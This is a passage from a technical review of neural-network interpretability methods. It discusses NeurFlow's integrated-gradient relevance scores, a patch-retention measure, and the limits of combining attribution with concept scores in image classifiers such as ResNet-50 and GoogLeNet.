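*NeurFlow*, which scores units by their effect on a unit in the next layer, avoids human labels altogether. Cao and colleagues cut images of one class into patches and define the concept of the upper unit $a$ as the set $V_a$ of the 50 patches that activate it most. The score of a lower unit $s$ is

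$$T(a, s) = \sum_{v\in V_a}\sum_q h_s(q)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial a}{\partial h_s(q)}.$$

The inner sum takes the gradient at $N = 50$ points as the activations rise from near zero to their values on the patch $v$. In the removal test described earlier, Cao and colleagues compare $V_a$ with $V'_a$, the top 50 patches without $s$, and measure the share of the original patches that remain:

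$$L = \frac{|V'_a \cap V_a|}{|V_a|}.$$

If 20 of the 50 patches remain, $L$ is 0.4.

For ten target units from ten classes, they compared $L$ with the absolute value of $T$. When they removed one lower unit at a time, the correlation was above 0.6 in every layer they tested in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and almost perfect in several layers of ResNet-50. A high score should mean that few patches remain, which would make the correlation negative, so these figures presumably leave out the minus sign. The correlation fell as they removed larger groups, up to 50 units at once, perhaps because adding up separate scores leaves out interactions between units.

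Averaged over group sizes, integrated gradients did better than layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient, and about as well as Gradient SHAP, a related method. Its advantage over choosing the units with the largest connecting weights was less consistent. After the 16 units that each method ranked highest were removed, integrated gradients left 8.2 percentage points fewer of the original patches than the weight-based choice in ResNet-50 (about four patches out of 50), but only 1.3 points fewer in GoogLeNet (less than one patch).

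This is good evidence that relevance scores can identify the units that shape what another unit detects, but not that relevance agrees with a human label. Suppose the top 50 patches of a unit all show dogs, and removing a lower unit replaces them with 50 different dogs. $L$ is then zero, the largest possible change, but the label "dog" fits as well as before. Or suppose the patches show 25 dogs and 25 cars, and the removal replaces the cars with more dogs. Half the original patches remain, but "dog" now fits much better. A unit that detects a pattern nobody can name could also give a perfect correlation between $T$ and $L$.

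Cao and colleagues add names afterwards by showing the patches to GPT-4o, a model that handles text and images. In pictures that ResNet-50 wrongly classified as bees, they found groups of units for pink petals and green backgrounds. Switching off these groups changed the predictions drastically, while switching off random units had a negligible effect. This shows that the groups matter to the predictions, but the names are based on inspecting example images.

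### The cost of a single number

Combining attribution with a concept-based measure can show how much a concept contributed to a prediction, which neither shows alone. For example, when a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, De Santis and colleagues found that "spotted" accounted for more than half of the "dalmatian" score. A concept vector can also represent a concept spread over many units, none of which matches it well by IoU.

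But the answer covers only the concepts someone thought to test. Participants in the study by Schrouff and colleagues wondered whether the list was complete, and whether scores of zero for every concept meant that the network would not predict "zebra". De Santis and colleagues can't tell how much of a prediction the tested concepts leave unexplained, because their scores don't add up to a known total. *HINT* can't handle concepts outside its hierarchy.

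Most of these methods also assume that a concept is a single direction. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that concept vectors can be inconsistent between layers, mixed up with each other, and dependent on where in the image the concept appears. If the vector for "striped" partly points towards "horse", a zebra classifier that uses only the animal's shape could appear to use stripes.

Combining the scores also hides whether they agree. In the "harbour" table, multiplying each unit's relevance by its concept score and adding the results gives

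$$0(0.25) + 4(0.01) - 1.5(0.20) + 3(0.22) = 0.40.$$

The total is positive, although the correlation between the two columns is −0.64. The sky unit and the ripple unit, where the columns differ most, add almost nothing to the total. The concept scores in this example belong to different concepts, but the same can happen with a single concept. De Santis and colleagues already compute a concept weight and attributions for every unit in a layer, so they could report the correlation between them, calculated before setting negative values to zero, with almost no extra computation.
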